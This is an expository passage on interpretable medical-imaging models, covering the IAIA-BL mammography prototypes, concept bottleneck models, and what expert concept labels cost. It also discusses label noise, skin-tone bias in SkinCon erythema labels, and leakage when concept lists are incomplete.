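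The training procedure rewarded correct predictions of the margin type, so any patch that helped predict the type could become a prototype, even one outside the mass. With few training images, accidental differences in the surrounding tissue can predict the type well enough. Cropping the images tightly around the mass would remove most of this tissue, but it can also make margins harder to classify. On a public mammography dataset, the AUC for recognising spiculated margins was 0.64 with tight crops and 0.80 with an extra 100 pixels on each side.

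### How annotations entered the mammography model

IAIA-BL, the revised model, has the same basic structure. It turns each image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, each represented by 512 numbers, and calculates the squared distance d between every patch and every prototype. It converts the distance to a similarity score:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The constant ε is small, so the score is large when the patch and prototype are very close and near 0 when they are far apart. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest score for each prototype. IAIA-BL averages the highest 5%, which is 9 of the 196 patches, because the margin runs around the mass and the margin's features appear in several places.

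A weighted sum of the prototype scores gives a score for each margin type, and a weighted sum of the three margin scores gives the probability of cancer. The researchers trained this last step separately, after training the margin classifier, so that the biopsy results could not alter what the margin scores meant, as they can in a jointly trained CBM.

Radiologists annotated the images at three levels of detail. Four of them drew a rectangle around each mass, and one labelled its margin type. For 30 of the roughly 440 training images (about 7%), a radiologist also marked the margin itself, circling its most prominent features and tracing the rest with a line.

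The annotations affect training through an added penalty. Let aⱼ be the map of how strongly prototype j matches each part of an annotated image, and let m be a mask that is 0 inside the region the radiologist marked and 1 elsewhere. For each annotated image, the penalty is

Σ (prototypes of the same margin type) ‖m × aⱼ‖ + Σ (prototypes of other types) ‖aⱼ‖

The bars stand for the overall size of the map, the square root of the sum of its squared values. A "spiculated" prototype is therefore penalized for matching anything outside the marked spicules in a spiculated mass, or anything at all in a mass of another type. For images without fine annotations, the rectangle around the mass replaces the marked region.

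Suppose an image has three parts, and a spiculated prototype matches the spicules with strength 3, the centre of the mass with strength 1 and healthy tissue with strength 4. The mask removes the spicules from the calculation, so the penalty is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1. If training changes the strengths to 4, 1 and 0, the penalty falls to 1.

### What the annotations improved

Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and with VGG-16 on 78 test images. VGG-16 is a standard network, and they explained its predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and a variant, Grad-CAM++. For each model, they took the 5% of pixels that the explanation highlighted most strongly and measured how many fell inside the mass and how many on the margin features the radiologist had marked.

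| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Kappa with the radiologist's labels | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Highlighted pixels inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Highlighted pixels on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

The three models classified margins about equally well, given the small test set. ProtoPNet had the highest AUC for separating spiculated margins from the others, at 0.97, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that about half of the area its prototypes highlighted lay outside the mass.

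The comparison of highlighted pixels is biased towards IAIA-BL, because its training penalised what the comparison measures. It still shows that a few annotations can change which pixels a network highlights without making it less accurate. The annotations probably did not make it more accurate either. In tests of different settings on the validation images, models trained without the penalty had some of the highest AUCs, and doubling the chosen penalty weight made performance worse. The improvement over ProtoPNet more likely came from averaging over several patches.

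Barnett and colleagues also point out that the model's kappa of 0.74 exceeds the 0.48–0.65 that earlier studies found between radiologists. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model was trained and tested on margin labels from the same radiologist, so it could raise its kappa by reproducing her habits.

IAIA-BL predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.84 on 75 masses, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information than the model. The confidence intervals overlap considerably. IAIA-BL predicts cancer from its margin scores alone, with weights of −16 for circumscribed, −10 for indistinct and +6 for spiculated. A radiologist can read these weights and dispute them, for example by asking whether an indistinct margin should count so heavily towards a benign result.

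The explanation can also show a radiologist why a prediction is wrong. In one case, the model misclassified a spiculated mass as circumscribed, and the highlighted area covered only a smooth section at the top of the mass, while the spicules were at the bottom.

Even so, the prototypes were less specific than their labels. According to *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), which presents a successor to the model, IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered more than the margin, and sometimes the whole lesion, which left any detailed analysis of the margin to the user. The successor compares images at several scales so that prototypes can match finer details. The 41% in the table is evidence of the same weakness, since most of the highlighted area lay inside the mass but away from the features the radiologist had marked.

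### Concepts that the network learns without names

A self-explaining neural network can do without a vocabulary during training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, begin with a weighted sum, which is easy to read, and let a network choose the weights afresh for each image:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in image x, and θᵢ(x) is the weight given to that concept for that image. If the weights could change without restriction, the formula would be no easier to understand than any other network. Training therefore penalises weights that change sharply between similar images, so the model behaves almost like an ordinary weighted sum around any one image.

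Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that concepts would ideally come from experts, and give the irregularity and elongation of a tumour as examples. If no concepts are supplied, the network learns its own. It must be able to reconstruct each image from the concept values, which encourages the concepts to preserve the relevant information, and it must describe each image with only a few concepts, which discourages overlap. These requirements don't give the learned concepts meanings, so a person interprets each one by looking at the training images in which its value is highest.

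Their demonstration used handwritten digits. One learned concept counted strongly towards the correct answer for two different digits, and its top examples suggested that it represented diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens. Another seemed to represent stylised twos. A non-expert could suggest these names, but naming a feature of a mammogram would require a radiologist, who might not recognise it. In Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, features learned in this way predicted the radiologists' findings no better than the features of a standard network.

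### Adding concepts after training

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets users correct a trained network's concepts even if developers did not build them in from the start. A probe alone does not allow such corrections. The method starts with an ordinary network trained without concept labels and a smaller validation set with concept labels.

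1. They train a probe on the validation set to predict the concepts from the numbers in one layer, z.
2. When a user corrects a concept, a search procedure finds new numbers z′ that are close to z but from which the probe predicts the corrected value.
3. The rest of the network runs on z′ and produces a new output.

The search minimises

λ × (error of the probe's prediction from z′) + (distance between z and z′)

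so a larger λ enforces the correction more strictly, at the price of a larger change to the network's numbers.

Correcting a probe's score can leave the network's output unchanged. For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, z = (1, 0), and a probe scores pneumonia as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, which gives 0.6. If a doctor raises the score to 1.6, the nearest numbers that produce it are (1.6, 0.8). If the rest of the network computes 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second, its output is 0.8 both before and after the correction, because it does not use the information that the probe detects in the layer.

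Laguna and colleagues saw this kind of failure in chest X-rays. They used two public collections with 14 labels taken from radiologists' reports. One label, whether the X-ray had any finding, was the outcome to predict, and the other 13 served as concepts. Correcting concepts in the ordinary network did not improve its predictions. They suggest that the network may not have relied strongly on those concepts.

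They then fine-tuned the part of the network after the edited layer to give the right output when the concepts were correct. In the example above, fine-tuning might change the calculation to the first number plus half of the second, so the correction would raise the output from 1 to 2. The fine-tuned networks responded to corrections better than a CBM did. They were also more accurate before any correction, with an AUC of 0.808 on the larger of the paper's two chest X-ray analyses, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the CBM.

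The outcome makes this an unusually favourable test for corrections, because an X-ray that a doctor confirms shows pneumonia has a finding by definition. Predicting a biopsy result from the same concepts would be harder. The concept labels also took little effort to obtain, because they came from reports that radiologists had already written.

On artificial data, corrections to the fine-tuned network remained useful when the researchers cut the validation set to 0.5% of its original size. The concepts fully determined the outcome in that experiment, so the figure is a poor guide to how many labelled X-rays a hospital would need. The results do contradict the claim that concepts must always be present from the start. Developers can add them later, using labels for only part of the data. With chest X-rays, however, developers could not leave the network unchanged, because it had to learn at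 some stage to depend on the concepts.

The fine-tuned network also remains partly a black box because the edited layer carries information other than the concepts. A doctor can correct the prediction through named findings but cannot see everything that led to it.

### Whether the expert's work disappears

The table compares what each design needs from experts in addition to the outcome that every design learns to predict.

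| Design | Vocabulary | Labels | Rules | When experts contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | List of findings | Each finding in each training image | Optional | Before training |
| Retinal tissue map | 15 tissue and artefact classes | Outlines in a few slices of 877 scans | Urgency of each diagnosis | Before training |
| Concept whitening | Names of the chosen concepts | A set of example images per concept | None | Before training |
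| ProtoPNet | None | None | None | When reading the prototypes |
| IAIA-BL | Three margin types | Margin type and location of each mass, plus 30 fine annotations | None | Before training and when checking prototypes |
| Self-explaining network with learned concepts | None | None | None | When naming the concepts |
| Ordinary network with added concepts | List of findings | Each finding in a validation set | None | After the first round of training |

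Two of these designs need no expert concepts for training, which can greatly reduce the work experts have to do. If a network learned ten concepts and a radiologist looked at nine examples of each, she would view 90 images. By comparison, the knee CBM's training set contained about 213,000 concept values.

She could name each concept from those 90 images, but she couldn't be sure the names were right. If all nine examples of one concept show a narrowed joint, the concept might represent narrowing, severe arthritis in general, or the X-ray machine at a clinic that sees the worst cases. To tell these apart, she would have to examine knees that have one of these properties without the others, and record which show narrowing. She would then be labelling concepts again, though on a sample chosen for this test rather than the whole training set.

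The mammography model went through this sequence. ProtoPNet needed no annotations of where the margin was, but someone had to inspect its prototypes to find that they contained healthy tissue. A radiologist then had to annotate images to correct the fault. The researchers kept checking prototypes after the annotations. In a variant of IAIA-BL, they removed one from the "indistinct" group because the network weighted it more heavily towards "circumscribed".

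Designs without expert concepts therefore usually reduce the expert's work, and mostly shift it from labelling images to naming and checking the features the network learns. They remove this work only where nobody needs the names. For example, a radiologist who is shown a similar mass with a known biopsy result can judge the resemblance herself without knowing what the network's features represent. But she has to work out which aspect of the two images matters, and a non-specialist, who might benefit most from the help, is less able to do so.

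## What concept labels cost and how far experts agree on them

Labelling medical concepts such as a blue-white veil or a small bone spur takes a trained reader, so fewer people can do the work and each hour costs more than it does for everyday images. By contrast, Koh and colleagues' bird experiment used photographs from CUB, a public collection in which non-expert crowd workers recorded 312 attributes, such as wing colour, for 11,788 images, or about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements. Similarly, the driving dataset BDD-OIA pairs a car's actions with reasons that any driver can recognise, such as a red light.

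Bird labels are also easier to clean. The crowd workers' labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. This is reasonable because birds of one species look much alike. But knees with the same arthritis grade can show different findings, so a vote across knees would erase real differences between patients.

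Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *SkinCon*, point out that medicine has an advantage, because dermatologists learn a standard vocabulary in training, while the creators of everyday image collections have to choose their own attributes. The *SkinCon* labeller needed no detailed explanation of the terms. Someone must still apply the vocabulary to every image, and Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, conclude that the cost of doing so limits how far such models can scale. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, note that adding a concept later requires developers to retrain the CBM and someone to go back through the images to label it.

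### How medical datasets got their labels

SkinCon covers skin disease in general. Two dermatologists, with five and six years' experience, chose 48 terms for the common shapes, textures and colours of skin lesions. A single dermatologist then labelled each image with the terms that applied. The dataset has 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection drawn from two online atlases, and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images, where biopsies confirmed the diagnoses.

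Some findings are far more common than others. In the Fitzpatrick images, the labeller marked erythema (redness) 2,139 times but found only five burrows, the tracks scabies mites leave in the skin. Only 22 of the 48 concepts appear in at least 50 of these images. Daneshjou and colleagues found that simple concept detectors stopped improving at about 50 examples, and they left the other 26 concepts out of their experiments. Rare findings were also dropped from the knee model.

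Derm7pt is narrower, with 1,011 lesions labelled for the seven criteria of the melanoma checklist, or 7,077 judgements in total. Patrício and colleagues used only its melanomas and ordinary moles, and their training set had 346 lesions, including 90 melanomas. If a criterion appeared in one melanoma in ten, a model would have had about nine melanomas from which to learn it.

LIDC-IDRI has more readers per image. It consists of 1,018 chest CT scans, each read by four radiologists in two rounds. They first worked alone, then saw one another's anonymous marks and could revise their own, but they didn't have to agree. Each radiologist also rated features such as spiculation for every nodule they considered at least 3 mm across. Of the 2,669 nodules that at least one radiologist marked as this size, only 928 (35%) were marked as such by all four. Many nodules have fewer than four ratings because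 the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a nodule of that size to rate.

### The hours behind the labels

Labelling SkinCon's 3,886 images for 48 concepts involves 186,528 judgements, which would take a dermatologist about 104 hours at two seconds each. The true figure may be lower, because the labeller only had to tick the findings that were present, about three per image. At one minute per image, the work would take 65 hours. Both speeds are illustrative, but they suggest that labelling a dataset of this size takes a specialist weeks rather than years.

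That time buys one opinion per image. Three independent readers would need three times as long, or 195 hours at one minute per image.

Examples of rare findings take much longer to collect. Burrows appear in 5 of the 3,230 Fitzpatrick images, so a dermatologist would have to look through about 32,300 similar images to find 50, which would take around 540 hours at the same speed. Searching medical records for scabies would find burrows sooner, but this works only for findings closely tied to a known diagnosis.

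### What 94% agreement means

Daneshjou and colleagues checked their SkinCon labels in two ways. First, a dermatologist reviewed 323 images together with their labels and accepted 1,056 of the 1,082 ticked findings (97.6%). This check did not test for findings the labeller had missed, and seeing a colleague's answers may have encouraged agreement. Second, two other dermatologists labelled 956 images independently. They agreed with the SkinCon labels 94% of the time overall and 92% on the Fitzpatrick images.

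These percentages are not corrected for chance, which matters when most findings are absent. The labeller ticked about 6.5% of the possible findings in the Fitzpatrick images, so a person who ticked nothing at all would match 93.5% of the labels. Two people ticking 6.5% at random would agree about 88% of the time. If the reported 92% counts every present-or-absent judgement, then

κ = (0.92 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.3

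which is weak agreement. If it counts only the findings that somebody ticked, 92% is strong. Daneshjou and colleagues do not say which they counted.

*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, compared SkinCon with SkinCAP, a set of dermatologist-checked captions for the same photographs. Among 643 images that SkinCon labels as free of erythema, the captions mention redness in 188 (29%). For hyperpigmentation, or darkened skin, the captions contradict SkinCon in 42 of 1,604 images (3%). A caption is not a systematic checklist, and its writer may mention redness because the diagnosis leads them to expect it. Still, the gap suggests that one overall agreement figure hides large differences between findings.

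Radiologists also disagree about findings that matter to a diagnosis. Barnett and colleagues cite kappas of 0.48–0.65 for agreement on the margins of breast masses.

### Why experts disagree

Experts can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) distinguishes variability between observers, which often reflects inherent uncertainty, from label error, which assumes that each image has one correct label.

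Experts can disagree on a label because one of them made an error, such as a radiologist overlooking a bone spur that they would see on a second look. A second reader can catch such errors. Experts can also disagree because the image lacks information. SkinCon's "macule" and "patch" are both flat lesions, but a macule is less than 1 cm across and a patch is more than 1 cm. If the photograph contains no ruler, two dermatologists can apply these definitions correctly and still choose different labels because they guess different sizes. Including a ruler would help more than adding another dermatologist. Sometimes the image itself is ambiguous. For example, a faint line could be a spicule or a normal strand of tissue, and neither more care nor a better definition will settle which it is.

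Most datasets reduce such disagreements to one label per image. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity, so models should be trained on the spread of votes instead. Its examples come from language tasks, but the argument applies to scans too. Suppose four radiologists rate a nodule's spiculation from 1 to 5. The average is 3 if all four answer 3, but it is also 3 if two answer 1 and two answer 5, even though nobody in the second case thought the nodule was moderately spiculated. A majority vote also loses information, because votes of 4–0 and 3–1 both become "present". Recording the 3–1 vote as 0.75 would preserve the disagreement.

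Keeping the spread of readers' labels requires several readers per image, which costs several times as much as using one. Most SkinCon images had only one labeller, so the spread could not have been kept for the whole dataset. The spread also does not reveal a mistake that every reader makes, because their labels agree.

### What random errors do to a CBM

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of labelling errors by adding them deliberately. They used the CUB bird dataset, which has 112 concepts, and a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability and changed the species labels at the same rate. Flipping the concept labels alone reduced accuracy almost as much as changing both. The table gives the accuracy of CBMs whose two parts were trained independently.

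| Labels changed | Bird species | Bird concepts | Animal species | Animal concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

A small loss of concept accuracy can cause a large loss of species accuracy. With 112 concepts, a fall from 96.5% to 93.8% raises the average number of wrong concepts per photograph from about four to about seven. Two similar species may differ in only a few attributes, so the extra errors can easily make the model mistake one for the other. Animal classification, which had fewer and more distinct classes, lost fairly little accuracy with 20% noise. Neither experiment used medical images, and a model that sorts knees into four grades has fewer classes to confuse than one that separates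 200 bird species.

The errors harmed some concepts more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average, as it did for about 23% of the bird concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and stayed at 98.6% on the others. Susceptible concepts lose more accuracy by definition, but the others could have lost more than they did. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that counted most towards the prediction were all susceptible.

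One likely reason is that the same error rate makes more of the "present" labels wrong when a finding is rare. Suppose a finding is present in 50 of 1,000 images and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. Ten of the true cases are then labelled "absent" and 190 of the other images are labelled "present", so only 40 of the 230 images labelled "present" (17%) show the finding. If the finding were present in half of the images, 80% of the "present" labels would be correct.

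This also shows why random flipping poorly imitates specialists' mistakes. A competent dermatologist would not report burrows in a fifth of the patients who have none. Experts probably overlook rare findings more often than they invent them, so a given error rate should do less harm to a rare finding than it did in this experiment. The 40% rate is also extreme. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a recheck of animal photographs in the widely used ImageNet collection that found 12% of the labels wrong.

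Training both parts of the CBM together protected its final predictions but not its concept predictions. With 40% of labels changed, a joint CBM identified 50.1% of the birds, compared with 4.0% for the independent CBM, but its concept accuracy was 57.3%. On the animals, it got 81.7% of the species and 57.4% of the concepts right. Leakage could plausibly explain this gap, and a hospital that checked only the diagnoses would not notice the problem.

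Correcting the predicted concepts afterwards did not fully repair the damage from noisy training labels. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the bird model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, but the one trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1%. Its diagnosis head had learned the wrong relationship between attributes and species, so it often misidentified birds even when given the correct attributes.

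### Repairs and their limits

Park and colleagues tried a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for network settings w that give a low error. This method looks for settings where the error stays low even after the most harmful small change ε:

choose w to minimise the largest value of error(w + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Such settings are meant to depend less on any one wrong label. With 20% noise, the method raised accuracy at classifying birds from 50.3% to 54.2%. It also raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with no added noise, so much of the benefit may come from better training in general.

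Correcting the model's most uncertain concepts during use raised accuracy more than correcting concepts at random. A concept's uncertainty is greatest when the model gives it a probability of 0.5. With 20% noise and ordinary training, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while correcting ten at random raised it to 62.1%. With 40% noise, even the better strategy reached only 10.7%. The corrections came from recorded labels. In a clinic, a doctor would have to supply them for every new patient, which would offset some of the expert work saved on the training labels.

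Penaloza and colleagues changed the training penalty instead. They found that mislabelled concepts could reduce performance by 25% in some cases, and they point out that a label can be wrong even when the expert was right. Developers often crop training images at random, and a crop can remove the finding while its label remains "present".

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The label pulls the model towards itself with a strength of 1 − p under the usual penalty, and with an average strength of (1 − p)² under the proposed one. When the model is undecided (p = 0.5), the pull falls from 0.5 to 0.25. When the model confidently contradicts the label (p = 0.1), the pull falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, so a glaring labelling error still has most of its effect. The proposed penalty nevertheless outperformed the usual one on three datasets, with and without added noise.

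A simpler precaution is to leave doubtful labels blank. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) examines models trained jointly by several institutions that label different concepts, and compares the effects of deleting and corrupting labels. Wrong labels did more harm overall than missing ones. In one experiment, deleting 90% of the concept labels reduced accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points for one type of model, but from 69.9% to 56.8% for another. The greater harm from wrong labels is a reason to avoid the shortcut in the knee data, where findings that nobody had assessed were entered as 0, which could be false, instead of being left blank.

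### Errors that follow skin colour

Random labeling errors tend to contradict one another, which gives a model some chance of learning the correct pattern. Labels for redness, however, may be wrong in a consistent direction. Redness is harder to see on dark skin because there is less contrast between red and green and the surrounding pigment can mask it. Li and colleagues tested whether SkinCon's labels reflect this difficulty. They removed near-duplicate photographs, which reduced the Fitzpatrick images from 3,230 to 2,217, and compared 242 images of dark skin with 1,176 of light skin.

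They compared images of light and dark skin with the same disease, so that differences in which diseases each group had would not distort the result. The odds of an erythema label on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. For example, if 60% of light-skinned patients with a disease had the label (odds of 1.5), about 20% of dark-skinned patients with that disease would have it (odds of 0.26). Labels for darkened and lightened skin were more common on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Labels for papules and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

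Part of this pattern may be real, since inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin. For erythema (redness), Li and colleagues consider poor visibility the most plausible explanation, but they could not confirm that the labeller had missed it. If the labeller had, then among images that SkinCon labels as free of erythema, the SkinCAP captions should mention redness more often on dark skin. The odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.81), and the comparison used only 109 images. The dermatologists who checked the captions saw the same photographs, so they could have missed the same redness.

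A concept model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, although it was not given the patients' skin type. This makes possible omissions hard to find. Li and colleagues tested three error detectors, each based on a trained concept model, on the images that SkinCon labels as free of erythema. They counted an image as a possible omission if its caption mentioned redness.

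| Way of ranking suspected omissions | AUC |
|---|---|
| How often SkinCon labels erythema in that disease | 0.72 |
| How strongly the model sided with the label during training | 0.65 |
| How probable a model trained without the image finds the label | 0.63 |
| How little evidence the model has for its prediction | 0.48 |

The best method did not use the image. It may have had an unfair advantage, since the caption writers also proposed diagnoses and may have mentioned redness because they expected it. But the detectors have a basic problem, because the predictions of a model that has learned to miss faint redness will match labels that also miss it.

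Acting on a detector's suggestions could make the labels worse. One detector flagged "present" labels for erythema (redness) as suspect about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged "absent" labels only about half as often on dark skin. Following its suggestions would have removed erythema labels from dark skin at a higher rate than from light skin.

These results also cast doubt on correcting the most uncertain concepts first. Uncertainty helped identify random errors on bird images, but Li and colleagues' measure of it ranked the possible erythema omissions no better than chance. This is not a direct test, because Park and colleagues used a different measure. A doctor who corrects the concept from the same photograph may also miss the erythema.

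Better definitions can fix part of the problem. Li and colleagues recommend that labelling instructions describe how erythema looks on dark skin, where it is often violet or dusky instead of red. They also recommend comparing label rates across skin tones for every concept. Both steps are cheap compared with relabelling the dataset, but the comparison needs enough images of dark skin and cannot identify which labels are wrong.

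### When extra labels cost less than extra patients

Expert labels can still save money if they reduce the number of patients a study needs. Koh and colleagues' knee CBM matched the standard network with a quarter of the images. Let a be the cost of obtaining and grading one image, b the cost of labelling its findings, and s the share of the images that the CBM needs. For every image in the standard network's training set, the CBM costs s(a + b) and the standard network costs a, so the CBM is cheaper when

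b < a × (1 − s) / s

With s = 0.25, labelling the findings saves money as long as it costs less than three times as much as obtaining and grading the image. This condition is easy to meet when each new case requires a scan, a biopsy and a patient's consent. Labelling findings also makes sense for rare diseases, where there may be no more patients to recruit.

The calculation is different for a hospital with a large archive of images and recorded diagnoses, where *a* is close to zero and using more of the archive is cheaper than paying a specialist to label findings. If the archive's knee X-rays still need grading, and grading takes a minute per knee, labelling all ten findings is worthwhile only if it takes less than three minutes per knee. With three readers for each finding, each reader would have less than one minute per knee.

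The figure of a quarter comes from a single task, in which the findings largely define the grade. Less reliable labels would probably reduce the saving. If the CBM needed half of the images instead of a quarter, labelling the findings in an image would have to cost less than the image itself for there to be any saving. Labelling also can't add examples of a rare finding, such as burrows, to a dataset that has only five.

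## When the experts' list of concepts is incomplete

Perfect labels do not help a CBM with a finding that nobody put on the list. A list is complete if its concepts carry all the information in the image that bears on the outcome. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, expressed this condition as

I(y; x | c) = 0

Here x is the image, c is the set of true concept values, and y is the outcome. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who knows every concept value learns nothing more about the outcome by looking at the image.

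A list can be complete for one outcome and not for another. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports that a model given the radiologists' values for the ten knee findings predicted the arthritis grade with an error (RMSE) of only 0.16. Those ten findings are therefore nearly complete for predicting the grade, but they may be far from complete for predicting whether the patient will need a knee replacement within five years. A list of X-ray findings can also be complete without information that the image lacks, such as a family history of arthritis, even though that information may help to predict the disease.

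When the list is incomplete, a model that uses only what the listed concepts mean loses accuracy. If the model isn't limited to those meanings, the missing information can reach the diagnosis head encoded in the values of the listed concepts, which is called leakage.

### A hundred diseased knees and one missing finding

Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 100 diseased and 100 healthy knees, and its list of concepts contains only "bone spur". Of the diseased knees, 70 have a spur and the other 30 have only a finding that is not on the list. The healthy knees have neither.

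If the concept can only be 0 or 1, the model can detect at most 70 of the diseased knees without also flagging every healthy one, because the other 30 have a value of 0, just like the healthy knees. If the concept can be a fraction, the network can give those 30 knees a value of 0.3, and the diagnosis head can learn to classify any knee above 0.1 as diseased.

| Knees | Yes/no value | Fractional value | Fractional value after a radiologist's correction |
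|---|---|---|---|
| 70 diseased, with a spur | 1, diseased | 1, diseased | 1, diseased |
| 30 diseased, with the unlisted finding | 0, healthy | 0.3, diseased | 0, healthy |
| 100 healthy | 0, healthy | 0, healthy | 0, healthy |

The fractional model detects all 100 diseased knees, but its value no longer means "bone spur". If a radiologist looks at one of the 30 knees, sees no spur, and correctly sets the value to 0, the model changes its correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

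Joint training favors this arrangement. With yes/no values, the head's best prediction for each of the 130 knees without a spur is a 23% chance of disease, which leaves a total squared error of about 23. Marking the 30 diseased knees among them with 0.3 removes that error and adds a concept error of 30 × 0.3² = 2.7. Leakage therefore lowers the total whenever λ, the weight on concept errors, is below about 8.5, and Koh and colleagues used 1 for their knee model. A larger λ weakens the hidden signal but may not remove it, because a value of 0.1 could separate the 30 knees just as well with a concept error of only 0.3.

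The hospital could easily miss the problem, because if it checks the concept predictor by rounding each value to 0 or 1, all 200 knees get the right label for bone spurs.

### How researchers found leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) provided some of the early evidence from the real knee data by testing CBMs that used only one of the ten findings at a time. Predicting the grade from a finding's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Jointly trained CBMs, which predicted the finding from the X-ray and then the grade from that prediction, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. A prediction of a finding should not be more useful than the finding itself, so the predicted values must have carried other information about the grade. The lowest of these errors was close to the 0.42 that a joint CBM reached with all ten findings.

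CBMs trained in separate stages did about as well as the true finding, with errors of 0.56 to 0.79. This suggested that joint training caused the leakage, since it lets the grade influence the concept predictor. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) soon showed that separate training does not always prevent leakage.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. The researchers first trained the concept predictor without using the final task, then trained a head to classify each digit as odd or even from the two predicted probabilities. The head was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

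The probabilities were informative because they depend on how closely an image resembles a four or a five. Even when all of them are low, a nine might get a slightly higher probability for "four" than a zero does. The head can use these small differences to help identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that, in medicine, a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" may be a good guide to Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not.

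The next experiment left out a concept that the outcome depended on. The outcome was whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive. A model that knows the signs of only two can determine the outcome when they agree but has to guess when they differ. A network given the true values of two quantities had an AUC of 0.875, as expected. A joint CBM with the same two concepts had an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the omitted quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the three quantities were independent.

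Havasi and colleagues then showed that fractional concepts can leak even when the list is complete. They used the CUB bird photographs and hospital records, where the task was to predict a score that warns when a patient is deteriorating. For the birds, the table shows how often each model got all 112 concepts right at once and how often it got the species right.

| Bird model | All concepts right | Species right |
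|---|---|---|
| Fractional values, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Fractional values, joint training with λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes/no values | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes/no values, each prediction using the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Getting every concept right is a strict test, because one mistake in 112 counts as failure. Even so, the joint model identified four in five birds while almost never getting all of a bird's concepts right. When the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its accuracy fell, because the corrections erased the leaked information.

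They attribute the plain yes/no model's weakness to the CBM predicting each concept separately. An animal can't have both fur and scales, but a model that predicts each on its own may report both. A head can learn to allow for such conflicts when it receives fractions, which carry more information than a yes or no. Predicting the concepts in sequence, so that the prediction for scales depends on the one for fur, recovered most of the lost accuracy without leakage.

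### Measuring what is missing and what leaks

Havasi and colleagues also turn completeness into a score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the information that the concepts carry about the outcome, divided by the information that the concepts and the image together carry about it. C is 1 for a complete list of concepts and 0 for a list unrelated to the outcome.

For the 200 knees in the example, the X-ray fully determines the diagnosis, which provides 1 bit of information. Knowing whether there is a spur determines the diagnosis for 70 knees, but each of the other 130 still has a 23% chance of being diseased. The concept therefore provides about 0.49 bits, so C is 0.49. By this measure, the list is only about half complete, although it identifies 70% of the diseased knees.

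Nobody knows these quantities exactly for real images, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them by training a model that can also use unnamed concepts, then comparing its predictions with and without those concepts. The result depends on how much the model extracts from the image. If the model cannot detect a subtle sign of disease, a list that omits that sign will be scored as complete.

Leakage can also be measured in bits, as the information that the predicted concept values add about the outcome once the true values are known. In the example, leakage is 0 bits for the yes/no model and 0.51 bits for the fractional one. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also uses information theory to measure leakage.

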